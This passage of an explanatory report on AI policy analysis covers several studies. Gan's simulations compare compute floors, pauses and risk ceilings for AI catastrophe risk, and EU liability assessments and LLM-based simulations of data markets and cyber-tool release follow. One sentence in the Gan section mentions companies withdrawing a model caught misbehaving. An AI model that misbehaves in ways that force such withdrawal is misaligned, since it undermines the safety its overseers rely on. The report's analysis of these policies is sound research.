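| Compute floors | Gives 25% of computing power to safety research, 7.7% to capability research and the rest to customers |
| Pause with safety research | Stops capability research for 12 months, starting in month 1.5, and uses the freed computing power for safety research |
| Pause for customers | Stops all dedicated research for 12 months, starting in month 10, and serves customers instead |
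| Model lag | Does capability research with the AI model it had 21 months earlier |
| Safety floor | Moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone |
| Risk ceiling | Slows capability research whenever the hazard would exceed 4.9% a month, and uses the freed computing power for safety research |

Gan chose these settings so that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The safety floor causes no delay, and the other rules reach the 12-month limit. Gan uses the settings to compare the rules and does not present them as the best version of each.

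### How 75 and 40 percent become a productivity

Five judgements come from the AI Futures Project: a full-speed passage lasts 18 months, it carries a 75 percent risk, a ceiling on risk would reduce that figure to about 40 percent, there are three leading companies, and China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group gives the two risk figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control.

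Gan supplies the other assumptions. For example, Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard comes from operating models and half from moving to stronger ones, and that three-quarters of it falls in the last three months.

To calculate safety productivity, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole passage. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. Gan then assumes that the ceiling works like a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues with its usual 5 percent share. After the pause, development follows the same course as before.

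The pause itself adds only 0.018 to the hazard, because the first models are not very dangerous. The knowledge gained during the pause must therefore reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 36 percent of its original level. Over 12 months, the knowledge gained each month must cut all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

Gan chose the 12 months, since the AI Futures Project did not specify a length of delay for its 40 percent figure. If six months of delay achieved the same reduction, the same calculation would give a productivity of about 16 percent a month.

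Gan's method also attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to safety knowledge. The AI Futures Project expects a ceiling to work in other ways too, by giving companies a reason to choose safer but more expensive designs and to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. If those measures account for part of the fall, safety research is less productive than Gan estimates.

A third problem points the other way. When Gan simulates the risk ceiling directly, the ceiling leaves a 64.5 percent risk of catastrophe, but the calibration started from a judgement that such a ceiling would leave 40 percent. For the simulation to match that judgement, safety research would have to be more productive than the fitted value implies.

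### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a government can promise both to keep the hazard below 4.9 percent a month and to limit the delay to 12 months. That depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the most capable model in the scenario would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

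Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the research's share of that power by 20 but makes the research only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share, so the speed is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × √20. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months.

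The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted value, even 30 months of only safety research would be too little, so no rule could meet both the deadline and the safety requirement.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50, and put the remaining 87.5 percent into safety research. It needs one more halving than the minimum because advancing at full speed doubles the hazard of the final model.

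Between 0.57 and 0.69, the question is open. Gan has neither found a rule that works nor shown that none exists.

Under learn-then-replay, customers get no service until month 30. They lose 13 percent of the value of service over five years and all of its value over the first two. A milder version is enough if the government can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. The company then spends 7.5 months only on safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half over the first two.

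The 40 percent judgement affects how much room for error the government has. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan recalculates productivity for judgements of 30 and 50 percent. Productivity here is the share of later hazard that a month of ordinary safety research removes. The table adds the limits that Gan's formulas imply for these productivities if the ceiling stays at 4.9 percent.

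| Judged risk under the safety regime | Fitted productivity | No rule works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.0% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

The required productivity changes fairly little, but the fitted productivity falls by almost half. With a judgement of 50 percent, the fitted productivity is barely above what learn-then-replay requires, so a government that treated it as its best guess would have almost no margin for error.

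The result also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it no longer applies by the end of the passage, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity. The fitted value then falls within the range where the question is open.

Gan reports the same limits, 0.57 and 0.69, when the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75. They stay the same because Gan also tightens the ceiling, from 4.9 to about 1 percent a month. A government would probably set a fixed ceiling. If it kept the ceiling at 4.9 percent, the same formulas would put the limits at about 0.35 and 0.46, so both promises would be much easier to keep.

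### Which rules swap places

Gan tests the six rules under the main scenario and nine other versions of the safety technology. Three of these set productivity to a quarter, half or 1.5 times the fitted value. In the other six, productivity triples as models improve, half of early knowledge stops being useful, safety research benefits from growing computing power, safety research also advances capability, or some danger continues after the passage ends (two versions). Gan readjusts the rules each time to keep the delay at 12 months, and holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

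The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the risk. A minus sign means the rule raises the risk. The last column shows the results of a separate test in which safety research has no effect.

| Rule | Main scenario | Range over ten versions | Useless safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 | −5.4 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 | 4.9 |
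| Safety floor | 29.1 | 7.4 to 43.7 | 0 |
| Pause for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 | 3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 | Cannot be met |
| Model lag | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 | −16.8 |

In Gan's results for the ten versions, eight of the 15 pairs among the six rules never change order, even though the size of the effects varies several-fold. Compute floors and the pause with safety research always rank above the safety floor, which always ranks above the pause for customers and the model lag.

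The other seven pairs swap places at least once. Five of them involve the risk ceiling, which swaps with every other rule. The pause with safety research overtakes compute floors by 5.5 points when productivity is a quarter of the fitted value and by 0.3 points when it is half. The model lag overtakes the pause for customers in half of the versions.

The ceiling is so unstable because it takes effect late. At full speed, the hazard does not reach 4.9 percent until month 13, so the company carries on as usual until then. It then slows down sharply, with powerful models already in operation. If safety research is productive, the extra time soon makes those models safer. If it is not, the company spends a long time just under the ceiling. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is more than the risk at full speed.

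The ceiling ranks first in two versions. In one, safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and in the other it benefits from the growth in computing power. In both, a month of safety research achieves more late in the passage than early on, which is one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring a ceiling. The group's ranking of the two rules therefore differs from the ranking in Gan's main scenario at least partly because the two rest on different assumptions about how safety research will improve. Researchers could gather evidence on these assumptions by measuring how much each new generation of models speeds up safety work.

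Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause after which the company repeats the full-speed path. Starting immediately is best even if safety research later becomes three times as productive. If half of early knowledge also stops being useful, the best date moves to about month 9, but waiting until then reduces the risk by only three points more than pausing at once.

The ceiling's low rank in the main scenario also depends on how the company complies. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling and deadline but leaves a risk of only 2 percent at the fitted productivity, and the milder version leaves 8 percent. Compute floors leave about 16 percent, so a company that prepared for the ceiling from the start could make it the safest of the six rules. A company that expects a ceiling has some reason to prepare, but it would have to turn away customers long before the ceiling affected it.

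A consistent calibration would also improve the ceiling's result. At 1.5 times the fitted productivity, the simulated ceiling leaves a risk of about 15 percent, so a productivity between the fitted value and 1.5 times it should give the 40 percent risk that the AI Futures Project had in mind. The ceiling would then cut the risk by 35 percentage points. If the effects of the other rules change smoothly over that range, the ceiling would move from fifth to third or fourth, still behind compute floors and the pause with safety research.

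### When safety research achieves nothing

Some of the stable comparisons reverse if safety research is useless. Compute floors then raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model and learns nothing useful. These floors fall behind the safety floor and the pause for customers, though they beat both in all ten versions. The pause for customers also overtakes the safety floor.

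Both pauses still lower the risk slightly, because computing power keeps growing during a pause and the company moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. A pause lowers the risk only if it comes early. A 12-month pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

Compute floors still backfire when productivity is slightly above zero. They raise the risk by 4.6 points when productivity is 1 percent of its fitted value, but lower it by 15.3 points at 25 percent. A government can therefore judge whether compute floors are better than doing nothing without knowing productivity precisely, as long as it has good reason to believe that productivity is not very close to zero.

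Whether the ceiling appears to help also depends on what is held fixed when productivity changes. Suppose productivity is half the fitted value and the ceiling stays at 4.9 percent. If the full-speed risk is held at 75 percent, which implies that the models are less dangerous than in the main scenario, the ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent. If the models are as dangerous as in the main scenario, the full-speed risk is 94 percent and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. In both cases, the ceiling causes more than two years of delay, so the government would break its promise about the deadline.

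### What Gan proves

Several of Gan's results do not depend on the calibration. A rule that fixes shares of computing power produces the same dates however productive safety research is, so an error about that productivity makes the risk higher or lower than predicted, whereas under a ceiling it makes the delay longer or shorter. Gan also proves the formula for the minimum time that a ceiling requires, and proves that a constant cut in capability research raises the total risk if safety research achieves nothing and operating AI models carries some danger.

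These proofs hold for many possible relations between capability and danger, but they depend on the model's basic structure, such as the assumption that safety knowledge reduces every kind of hazard by the same percentage.

The ranking of the six rules has no such proof. It comes from simulations with particular settings, and even the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 come from one scenario. When Gan doubles the full-speed passage to 36 months, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and the ceiling at half the fitted productivity lowers the risk by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 6.6.

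The rules can also be compared only by how much delay they cause. Gan does not report what customers lose under each rule, so a government that cared about lost services as well as delay might rank the rules differently.

### Gan's six limits and the companion papers

Gan lists six limits of the analysis, including that the numbers are judgements, not estimates. Another is that computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, whereas a real company might buy more chips to make up for a limit on research. Gan also assumes that the danger of moving to stronger models does not depend on how quickly the company moves. If rapid jumps are especially dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

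Two of the main proofs about learn-then-replay assume that early safety knowledge remains fully useful, and the 0.69 limit depends heavily on this assumption.

The deadline is also a simplification because it represents a rival that never reacts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three companies choose how much computing power to put into capability research. Requiring each company to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. If all three choose the capability share that is best for them as a group, the risk falls to 4.1 percent. In a race, a rule that limits capability research can therefore reduce risk far more than one that only requires safety research.

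But the agreed share would lengthen the passage from 18 months to 69, far beyond the one-year deadline, so a government worried about China could not adopt that share alone. The race model also depends heavily on the 40 percent judgement. If the figure is above about 49 percent, no amount of competition in the model makes companies choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes, so the calibration fails.

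The paper on allocating computing power compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research to supply safety research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers reduces hazard more for each unit of service lost, provided that customers can use the computing power freed when capability research ends. Taking it from capability research becomes the better option if that research uses more than 64 percent of computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This favours taking it from capability research, though the figure includes free users and the company's internal use.

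That choice depends much less on safety productivity than the ranking of the six rules does. Gan compares fixed ways of dividing computing power under 13 versions of the safety technology. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capability, one division chosen in advance always comes within 0.3 points of the best available, for productivities between a quarter and 1.5 times the fitted value. The choice depends more on how customers value additional service, which economists may be able to estimate from the prices that AI companies charge.

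The remaining limit is enforcement, since Gan assumes that a regulator can measure the hazard and tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement is meant to remove the need to tell them apart, but a ceiling would still require an estimate of the hazard. Research that serves both purposes is a particular problem for the ceiling. If safety research advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount of capability research would, the ceiling raises the risk by 23.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.5. Compute floors still lower it by 58.6 points if the government knows about the overlap and adjusts the shares to keep the delay at 12 months.

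## Official and simulated rankings of AI liability rules

Gan filled gaps in the evidence with the judgement of one forecasting group. European Union officials faced similar gaps when they compared liability rules for AI, because most of the products were not yet on sale. They published monetary estimates, but these could not show which rule was best. Some researchers have since tried to fill such gaps by questioning language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

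### The European Parliament's first estimates

A 2019 study for the European Parliament found quantifying the benefits of EU action on AI liability "difficult and inconclusive". In 2020, the Parliament's research service nevertheless estimated that such action would encourage enough research and development to add €54.8 billion to the European economy by 2030. Including broader effects, such as fewer accidents and better health, raised the estimate to €498.3 billion.

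The broader effects make up almost nine-tenths of the larger figure, so that figure includes some of the harm that better rules might prevent. But both figures compare EU action with no EU action. They support common rules but don't show whether those rules should require proof of fault.

### The Commission's three options

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three options.

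The first would keep fault-based liability but make fault easier to prove. Victims could use the safety records that companies would have to keep under the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, which was then still a proposal. If a company had broken one of the Act's safety requirements, a court could presume that the breach had caused the damage. Victims would also get help if they could win only by proving what had happened inside the AI system. In each case, the company could try to prove that it was not liable.

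The second option would add strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, would adopt the measures in the first option and reconsider strict liability five years later.

### Where the €500 million came from

The European Commission estimated that its preferred option would raise the value of the EU's AI market by about €500 million to €1.1 billion in 2025. An annex to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) shows how officials reached this estimate. The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, had reviewed a draft in April.

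Officials estimated how much of the AI market suffered from legal uncertainty and differences between national laws, then multiplied that amount by 5 percent. Dividing their result by 5 percent gives an affected market of about €10 billion to €22 billion. The range in the result comes entirely from the range in market size, because officials used a single figure for the policy's effect, which is much harder to know.

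The 5 percent came from an economic study of six uses of AI, including self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and robotic vacuum cleaners. The study estimated that new liability rules would increase the production value of the affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7 percent. Officials extended this result to every affected sector.

But the rules in the study combined easier proof with strict liability for some uses, so they were closer to the second option than to the one the Commission chose. Officials allowed for this by taking the bottom of the range. That was a guess, because the right adjustment depends on how much of the gain came from strict liability. If half of the 5 percent came from strict liability, the chosen option would add only €250 million to €550 million.

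Officials assumed that insurers would charge 15 percent more for AI-related liability cover, which would add €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year to premiums across the EU. The estimated benefit, an increase in market value, is at least 30 times as large, but the two amounts measure different things. The increase in market value includes the cost of making the extra products, so it is not a net gain. The higher premiums mostly pay for harm that victims would otherwise have borne themselves.

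The Commission's own researchers estimated that, for robotic vacuum cleaners, easier proof would raise total welfare by €30 million to €54 million, with a little over a third of the gain going to consumers. Total welfare is closer to what an economist would want to compare across policies, but an estimate for a household appliance is a poor guide to systems that could cause serious injury.

Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation depended on the cost of care and the expected harm, but the European Commission's market estimate includes neither. Officials listed safer AI systems as a benefit without putting a value on it, and they had no estimate of how many victims currently go uncompensated. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that the expected problems had not yet arisen in any court cases.

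### Whether the numbers decided the choice

The Board approved the draft with reservations. It pointed out that the economic study "did not model the impacts of the options as described", and it doubted that businesses would gain more than they lost, a claim businesses themselves did not seem to believe. It also wanted officials to give more weight to the AI Act, which should prevent some harm before any liability rule applies.

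The Board's most damaging objection was that the first and third options looked identical, because a government that adopts the first can also review it after five years. The Board therefore told officials to give the two options equal scores, at least for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence. It also asked why the draft ignored the European Parliament's request for a complete reversal of the burden of proof. Because the draft left that option out, its ranking could not show whether it was better than the others.

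The published summary still ranked the third option first and repeated the same monetary estimates. Those estimates cannot be the reason for choosing the third option over the first, since both would have the same effects until the review. They also cannot be used to choose between easier proof and strict liability, because the 5 percent figure came from a study of both together. The European Commission acknowledges that it assessed the impacts mainly qualitatively.

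Its main argument was that it made sense to wait for more information before imposing strict liability. This is reasonable if the review would have had much better evidence. But member states would have had to report only what was already in their databases or what other laws required them to report. A review based on those records might have revealed little about, for example, victims who never sued.

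### Disagreement after the proposal

In 2024, a complementary assessment for the European Parliament criticised the Commission's analysis of the options, including its brief treatment of strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In July, another study for the Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. After six years of official studies, the EU's institutions still disagreed about the ranking. None of the monetary estimates measured the difference between strict liability and easing the burden of proof.

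The 2020 and 2022 estimates differ greatly, but they cover different policies, outcomes and dates. The dates explain only part of the gap. If the Commission's upper figure of €1.1 billion grew by 30 percent a year after 2025, the gains from 2025 to 2030 would total about €14 billion, or a quarter of the Parliament's €54.8 billion. The rest of the gap must come from differences in what the estimates include and in the assumed effect of the law. The €498.3 billion figure is even less comparable because it includes avoided accidents, while the Commission's does not.

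### A simulated market for hospital data

Hospitals and AI companies in China rarely disclose what they pay each other for patient data. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) therefore used a language model to estimate how each side values a sale, then simulated the market under six legal rules.

Zhang and Zhu began with fieldwork, including more than 30 interviews and several months inside the Shanghai Data Exchange. They then instructed DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to answer as the head of data procurement at an AI company. In each of 24 rounds, it had to choose one of two datasets or buy neither. In a second set of questions, it answered as the head of a hospital and had to accept or refuse an offer, given the price, the amount of data, the risk of harm and the strictness of enforcement. By varying these factors, Zhang and Zhu could estimate how much each one changed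 the price a buyer would pay or a hospital would accept.

The model that uses these estimates is agent-based, meaning it simulates many actors that follow simple rules and affect one another. Simulated hospitals and companies, spread over a map of China, bargain in pairs for 100 periods. Welfare is what buyers and sellers gain from trading, minus any harm that neither of them pays for. In the baseline, where the hospital bears all the liability, welfare is about 1.8 to 2 units per period.

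| Rule | Change in welfare | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only hospitals with patients' consent can sell | −1.517 | 0.133 |
| Low-risk data exempt from liability | 0.016 | 0.170 |
| Hospital immune from liability for harm | 0.103 | 0.225 |
| Buyer bears the risk of harm | 0.305 | 0.150 |
| Buyer bears the risk of harm and of penalties | 0.113 | 0.145 |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that welfare is highest when the buyer is liable for harm. That rule's estimate is the largest, but it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The results don't establish an order among the last four rules. Only the loss from requiring consent is clear, and it follows largely from the model's set-up, in which consent shrinks the market and patients' ability to refuse has no value.

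More runs would shrink the standard errors, but these errors reflect only chance differences between runs, not the possibility that real hospitals would answer differently from DeepSeek.

Zhang and Zhu explain the advantage of buyer liability by arguing that buyers can protect the data most cheaply once they have it. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it. Buyers in the model cannot spend anything on protection, so the gain must come from something else. If both sides valued a risk equally, moving it to the buyer would lower the buyer's offer and the hospital's asking price by the same amount, leaving the gain from a given trade unchanged.

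One possible source is the budget, which is a fixed amount that each simulated company can spend on data and excludes its share of the risk. When companies take on the risk, hospitals ask for less money, so the same budget buys more data. Zhang and Zhu could check this by also deducting the expected liability from the budget.

They validate the simulation by comparing it with the real market. Simulated trade clusters around Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing and declines with distance. This is a weak test, because they based the actors' locations on those of real hospitals and companies and built in a cost of distance. A better test is the share of trade that goes through official data exchanges, which is 3.58 percent in the simulation and about 2 to 5 percent in outside estimates. Neither comparison shows how the market would respond to a change in liability.

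The fieldwork offers a more direct test of DeepSeek's answers. The fieldwork suggested that prestigious hospitals would demand higher prices than others, and that strict enforcement would matter most for risky data. DeepSeek's answers showed no clear sign of either effect, and Zhang and Zhu left both out of the simulation. On these two points, either the fieldwork was misleading or DeepSeek was a poor substitute for hospital managers.

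Other evidence suggests that language models reproduce the effects of single factors better than the effects of combinations. Zhang and Zhu cite a replication of 156 experiments in which the models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of single-factor effects, but only 46 to 63 percent of effects that depended on two factors together. The models also tended to exaggerate the size of effects. Their weakness with combinations is a problem for comparing liability rules, because how much a risk costs a hospital may depend on how strictly the government enforces the law.

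### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice between release policies rather than liability rules. An AI company has a new model that can find and fix flaws in software, but attackers could use it to exploit the same flaws. The company can release it to everyone at once, keep it private, or give defenders access first.

A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it to users, who take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a released patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model in use.

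Landolt and colleagues could not observe these chances directly, so they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 test results and other evidence about five AI models and asked it to estimate the chances from the point of view of five security experts. For example, its estimates of the weekly chance of writing a working exploit averaged 14 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview.

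If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. The estimates therefore imply the following waits for a single flaw, ignoring attacks that start from a patch:

| Who has the newer model | Defender sends out a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

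Releasing the newer model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 to 3 weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead by 1.5 weeks.

In the full model, with two flaws, the best policy is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. To test the estimates, Landolt and colleagues drew new probabilities at random, using the disagreement among the five simulated experts as the measure of uncertainty. Giving defenders access first was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on which pair of successive AI models they compared.

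This probably understates the uncertainty, because all five experts were the same language model with different instructions. If GPT-5.1 consistently overestimates how easily AI can test patches, the five answers will share the error and still agree with one another. A panel of different language models would be a somewhat better test, although their training data overlap.

The ranking also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They set the weekly cost at 5 percent of the damage an attacker does in a week by exploiting an unpatched flaw. They had already found, in a simplified version of the model, that a temporary head start is best only within a certain range of costs, and they picked a value inside that range. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, some head start was best at every cost they examined. But their results imply that a 24-week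 head start is better than immediate release only if the weekly cost is below about 14.5 percent of that damage.

The direction of the result depends little on the numbers used, because defenders benefit from having a better tool than attackers and the model assumes that no attacker gets the new tool early. The language model's estimates mainly affect the size of the benefit and the length of the head start. Landolt and colleagues compare their result with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. This shows that defenders can use a head start, but not whether they did better than they would have under an immediate public release. The model also leaves out competing AI companies, which might release a similar tool before the 24 weeks are over.

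### Rating policies with rewritten stories

A language model can also estimate the effect of the policy itself. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) covers political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by AI. The method starts with short stories about each harm, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrites a story as if a set of policies were in force, and a language model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. The difference between the ratings is the estimated benefit of the policies.

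Members of the public had suggested the policies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI, and had rated how much they wanted each one. Barnett and colleagues rated the costs themselves. Because the 31 policies on political manipulation allow more than two billion combinations, they used a genetic algorithm to search for good ones, which repeatedly combines parts of the best sets found so far and makes occasional random changes.

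The recommended package depends heavily on the weights given to benefits, costs and public support. With equal weights, it usually contains one or two policies. If only the reduction in harm counts, it contains 11 on average. The weights are value judgements, and Barnett and colleagues present being able to vary them as an advantage of the method.

But the packages also differ between runs with the same weights. Two-thirds of the recommended packages were unique. A genetic algorithm can stop at a local optimum, as the code that produced the uncorrected table of AI pauses did. A government would need to know whether the packages differed because several scored almost equally or because the search was incomplete.

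To validate the language model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues compared them with those of 109 Americans on 18 stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, so the model can approximate average opinion reasonably well. But that average hides a great deal of disagreement among people. In a larger set of stories, their agreement averaged only 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

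Even a perfect match would show only that the language model can predict how people rate a story. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm reduction and that governments should use the method only to decide what to investigate further. A policy's actual effect depends on things like compliance, and a story can be written so that everybody complies.

The size of the reductions in severity is another reason for caution. The equal-weight packages, which usually contain one or two policies, reduce severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, while packages of about 11 policies reduce it by 1.76 points. The first one or two policies may provide most of the benefit, but a language model told to include a policy might also write a happier story whatever the policy is. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking for rewrites with a policy unrelated to the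 harm.

### Predictions checked against real policies

Language models would be a more credible source of parameters if they could predict the effects of past policies. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that 15 of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people checked only whether their results seemed plausible. Le and colleagues instead compared predictions with records of AI policies.

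Le and colleagues used 99 bills, 38 of which had become law, to test methods of predicting whether a bill would pass. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on the bills that passed with its accuracy on the bills that failed. A language model given the text of each bill scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86, because federal bills pass at a very different rate from others. Adding information about earlier events raised the language model's score to 0.89.

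Another experiment is directly relevant to studies that ask a language model to choose between options. Simulated organisations took a particular action unprompted in 5.8 percent of cases. This rose to 35.5 percent when another simulated organisation argued for the action, and to 40.5 percent when the prompt only mentioned it as an option. Arguing for the action apparently had no effect beyond that of mentioning it. If DeepSeek's answers about hospital data are similarly sensitive, the estimated preferences could depend on which options and risks Zhang and Zhu chose to describe.

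Training on past cases seems to help language models predict which groups a policy will benefit or harm. Le and colleagues trained a small model on earlier policies and tested it on later ones. It scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while much larger models without this training scored at most 0.68. Some of the advantage may come from learning how the researchers and their software labelled the cases. The labels also record only judgements about who gained or lost, not measurements of how much. To rank liability rules by social cost, a modeller would need past cases with measured harm, which the European Commission could not find for AI.

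## Choosing when several parameter values fit

Until someone collects such cases, governments will have to choose between AI policies without knowing how well precautions work. In the earlier example, with amounts again in billions of dollars, the AI company's accounts are consistent with any value of k, the effectiveness of care, from about 0.11 to 3.58. Strict liability is better if k is below about 0.77, and the mandate to spend $4 billion on care is better if k is above that. A government can use sensitivity analysis to find where such a ranking changes, and a decision rule to choose a policy without knowing k.

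### Changing one parameter or all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at baseline. Suppose that at baseline k is 0.5 and a company has assets of 100, all of which it would lose after an accident under strict liability.

| k | Company's assets | Social cost of strict liability | Social cost of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 25.6 | 48.6 |
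| 0.7 | 100 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 31.9 | 21.5 |

Strict liability is better in the first three rows, so a modeller who changes k and the assets separately would report that the ranking holds. But the ranking reverses when both change together. Gan's ten versions of the safety technology vary one assumption at a time, so they could miss reversals of this kind.

Changing one parameter at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on another. Halving the company's assets adds 18.6 to the cost of strict liability if k is 0.5, but only 13.3 if k is 0.7. In the last row, adding up the separate effects would put the mandate ahead by 15.7, but its actual lead is 10.4.

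Global methods vary all the parameters. In Morris screening, the modeller starts from a random combination of values, changes one parameter at a time, keeping each change, and repeats the process from other starting points. A parameter is important if changing it shifts the result a lot on average. If the size of the shift differs greatly between starting points, the parameter interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. With ten parameters, 20 rounds take 220 runs, which is manageable even for a slow model.

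Variance shares usually take thousands of runs but give a more exact answer. The modeller draws all the parameters at random and calculates how much of the variance in the results would disappear, on average, if the true value of one parameter were known. Any variance that the parameters don't explain separately comes from interactions between them.

Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and the harm from an accident is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000. Then k alone explains 50 percent of the variance in the difference in social cost between the two policies, the harm alone explains 15 percent, and their interaction explains 35 percent.

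The harm therefore contributes to half of the variance, although k alone decides the ranking here. Variance shares show which parameters determine the amount at stake. To find which ones determine the ranking, a modeller should instead count how often changing each parameter changes which policy is better.

### Three ways to choose

The usual decision rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected cost, which requires a probability for each value of k. Two other rules don't need probabilities. Worst-case choice means choosing the policy whose highest possible cost is lowest. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose highest regret is lowest, where regret is how much more a policy costs than the best available policy at the same k.

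| k | Cost of strict liability | Cost of the mandate | Regret of strict liability | Regret of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.6 | 48.6 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Largest | 25.6 | 48.6 | 4.3 | 23.0 |

The mandate costs less at two of the three values of k, but strict liability is the better choice under both the worst-case and minimax regret rules. Strict liability also has the lower expected cost if all three values are equally likely. The mandate has the lower expected cost only if the probability that k is 0.5 is below about 14 percent, assuming the other two values are equally likely.

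The rules can select different policies. Suppose engineers can rule out values of k below 0.7 but none between 0.7 and 3.58. Both policies then do worst at k = 0.7, where strict liability costs 18.6 and the mandate costs 21.5, so worst-case choice still selects strict liability. Minimax regret selects the mandate, because its largest regret is 2.9, compared with 5.0 for strict liability at a k of about 1.2. The table above doesn't show the 5.0 because it includes only three values of k.

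A government can also use these rules to choose how much spending to mandate. If it can set any level and k is 0.5, 1 or 2, it would make the company spend 10.2 under worst-case choice, 8.1 under expected cost with equal weights, and 7.3 under minimax regret, all far above the original 4. Even a mandate of 6 costs less than strict liability at each of the three values of k, so the government's original shortlist left out a policy better than both of those on it.

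### Regret and climate policy

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, applied these ideas to six climate models with different estimates of the warming caused by a trillion tons of carbon, ranging from 1.57 to 2.44°C. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts that would minimise the cost of the cuts plus the damage from warming. They then calculated how much would be lost by following each path if a different model were correct.

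Worst-case choice selects the path based on the model with the most warming. If the mildest model is correct, that path costs 0.049 more than necessary, on a scale where the lowest achievable cost is between 0.29 and 0.55. Minimax regret selects the path based on the third-mildest model, which never costs more than 0.021 above the lowest achievable cost. The paper mistakenly reports the minimax regret as 0.017, which is the most that any of the six paths would lose if the third-mildest model were correct, but this doesn't change which path the rule selects.

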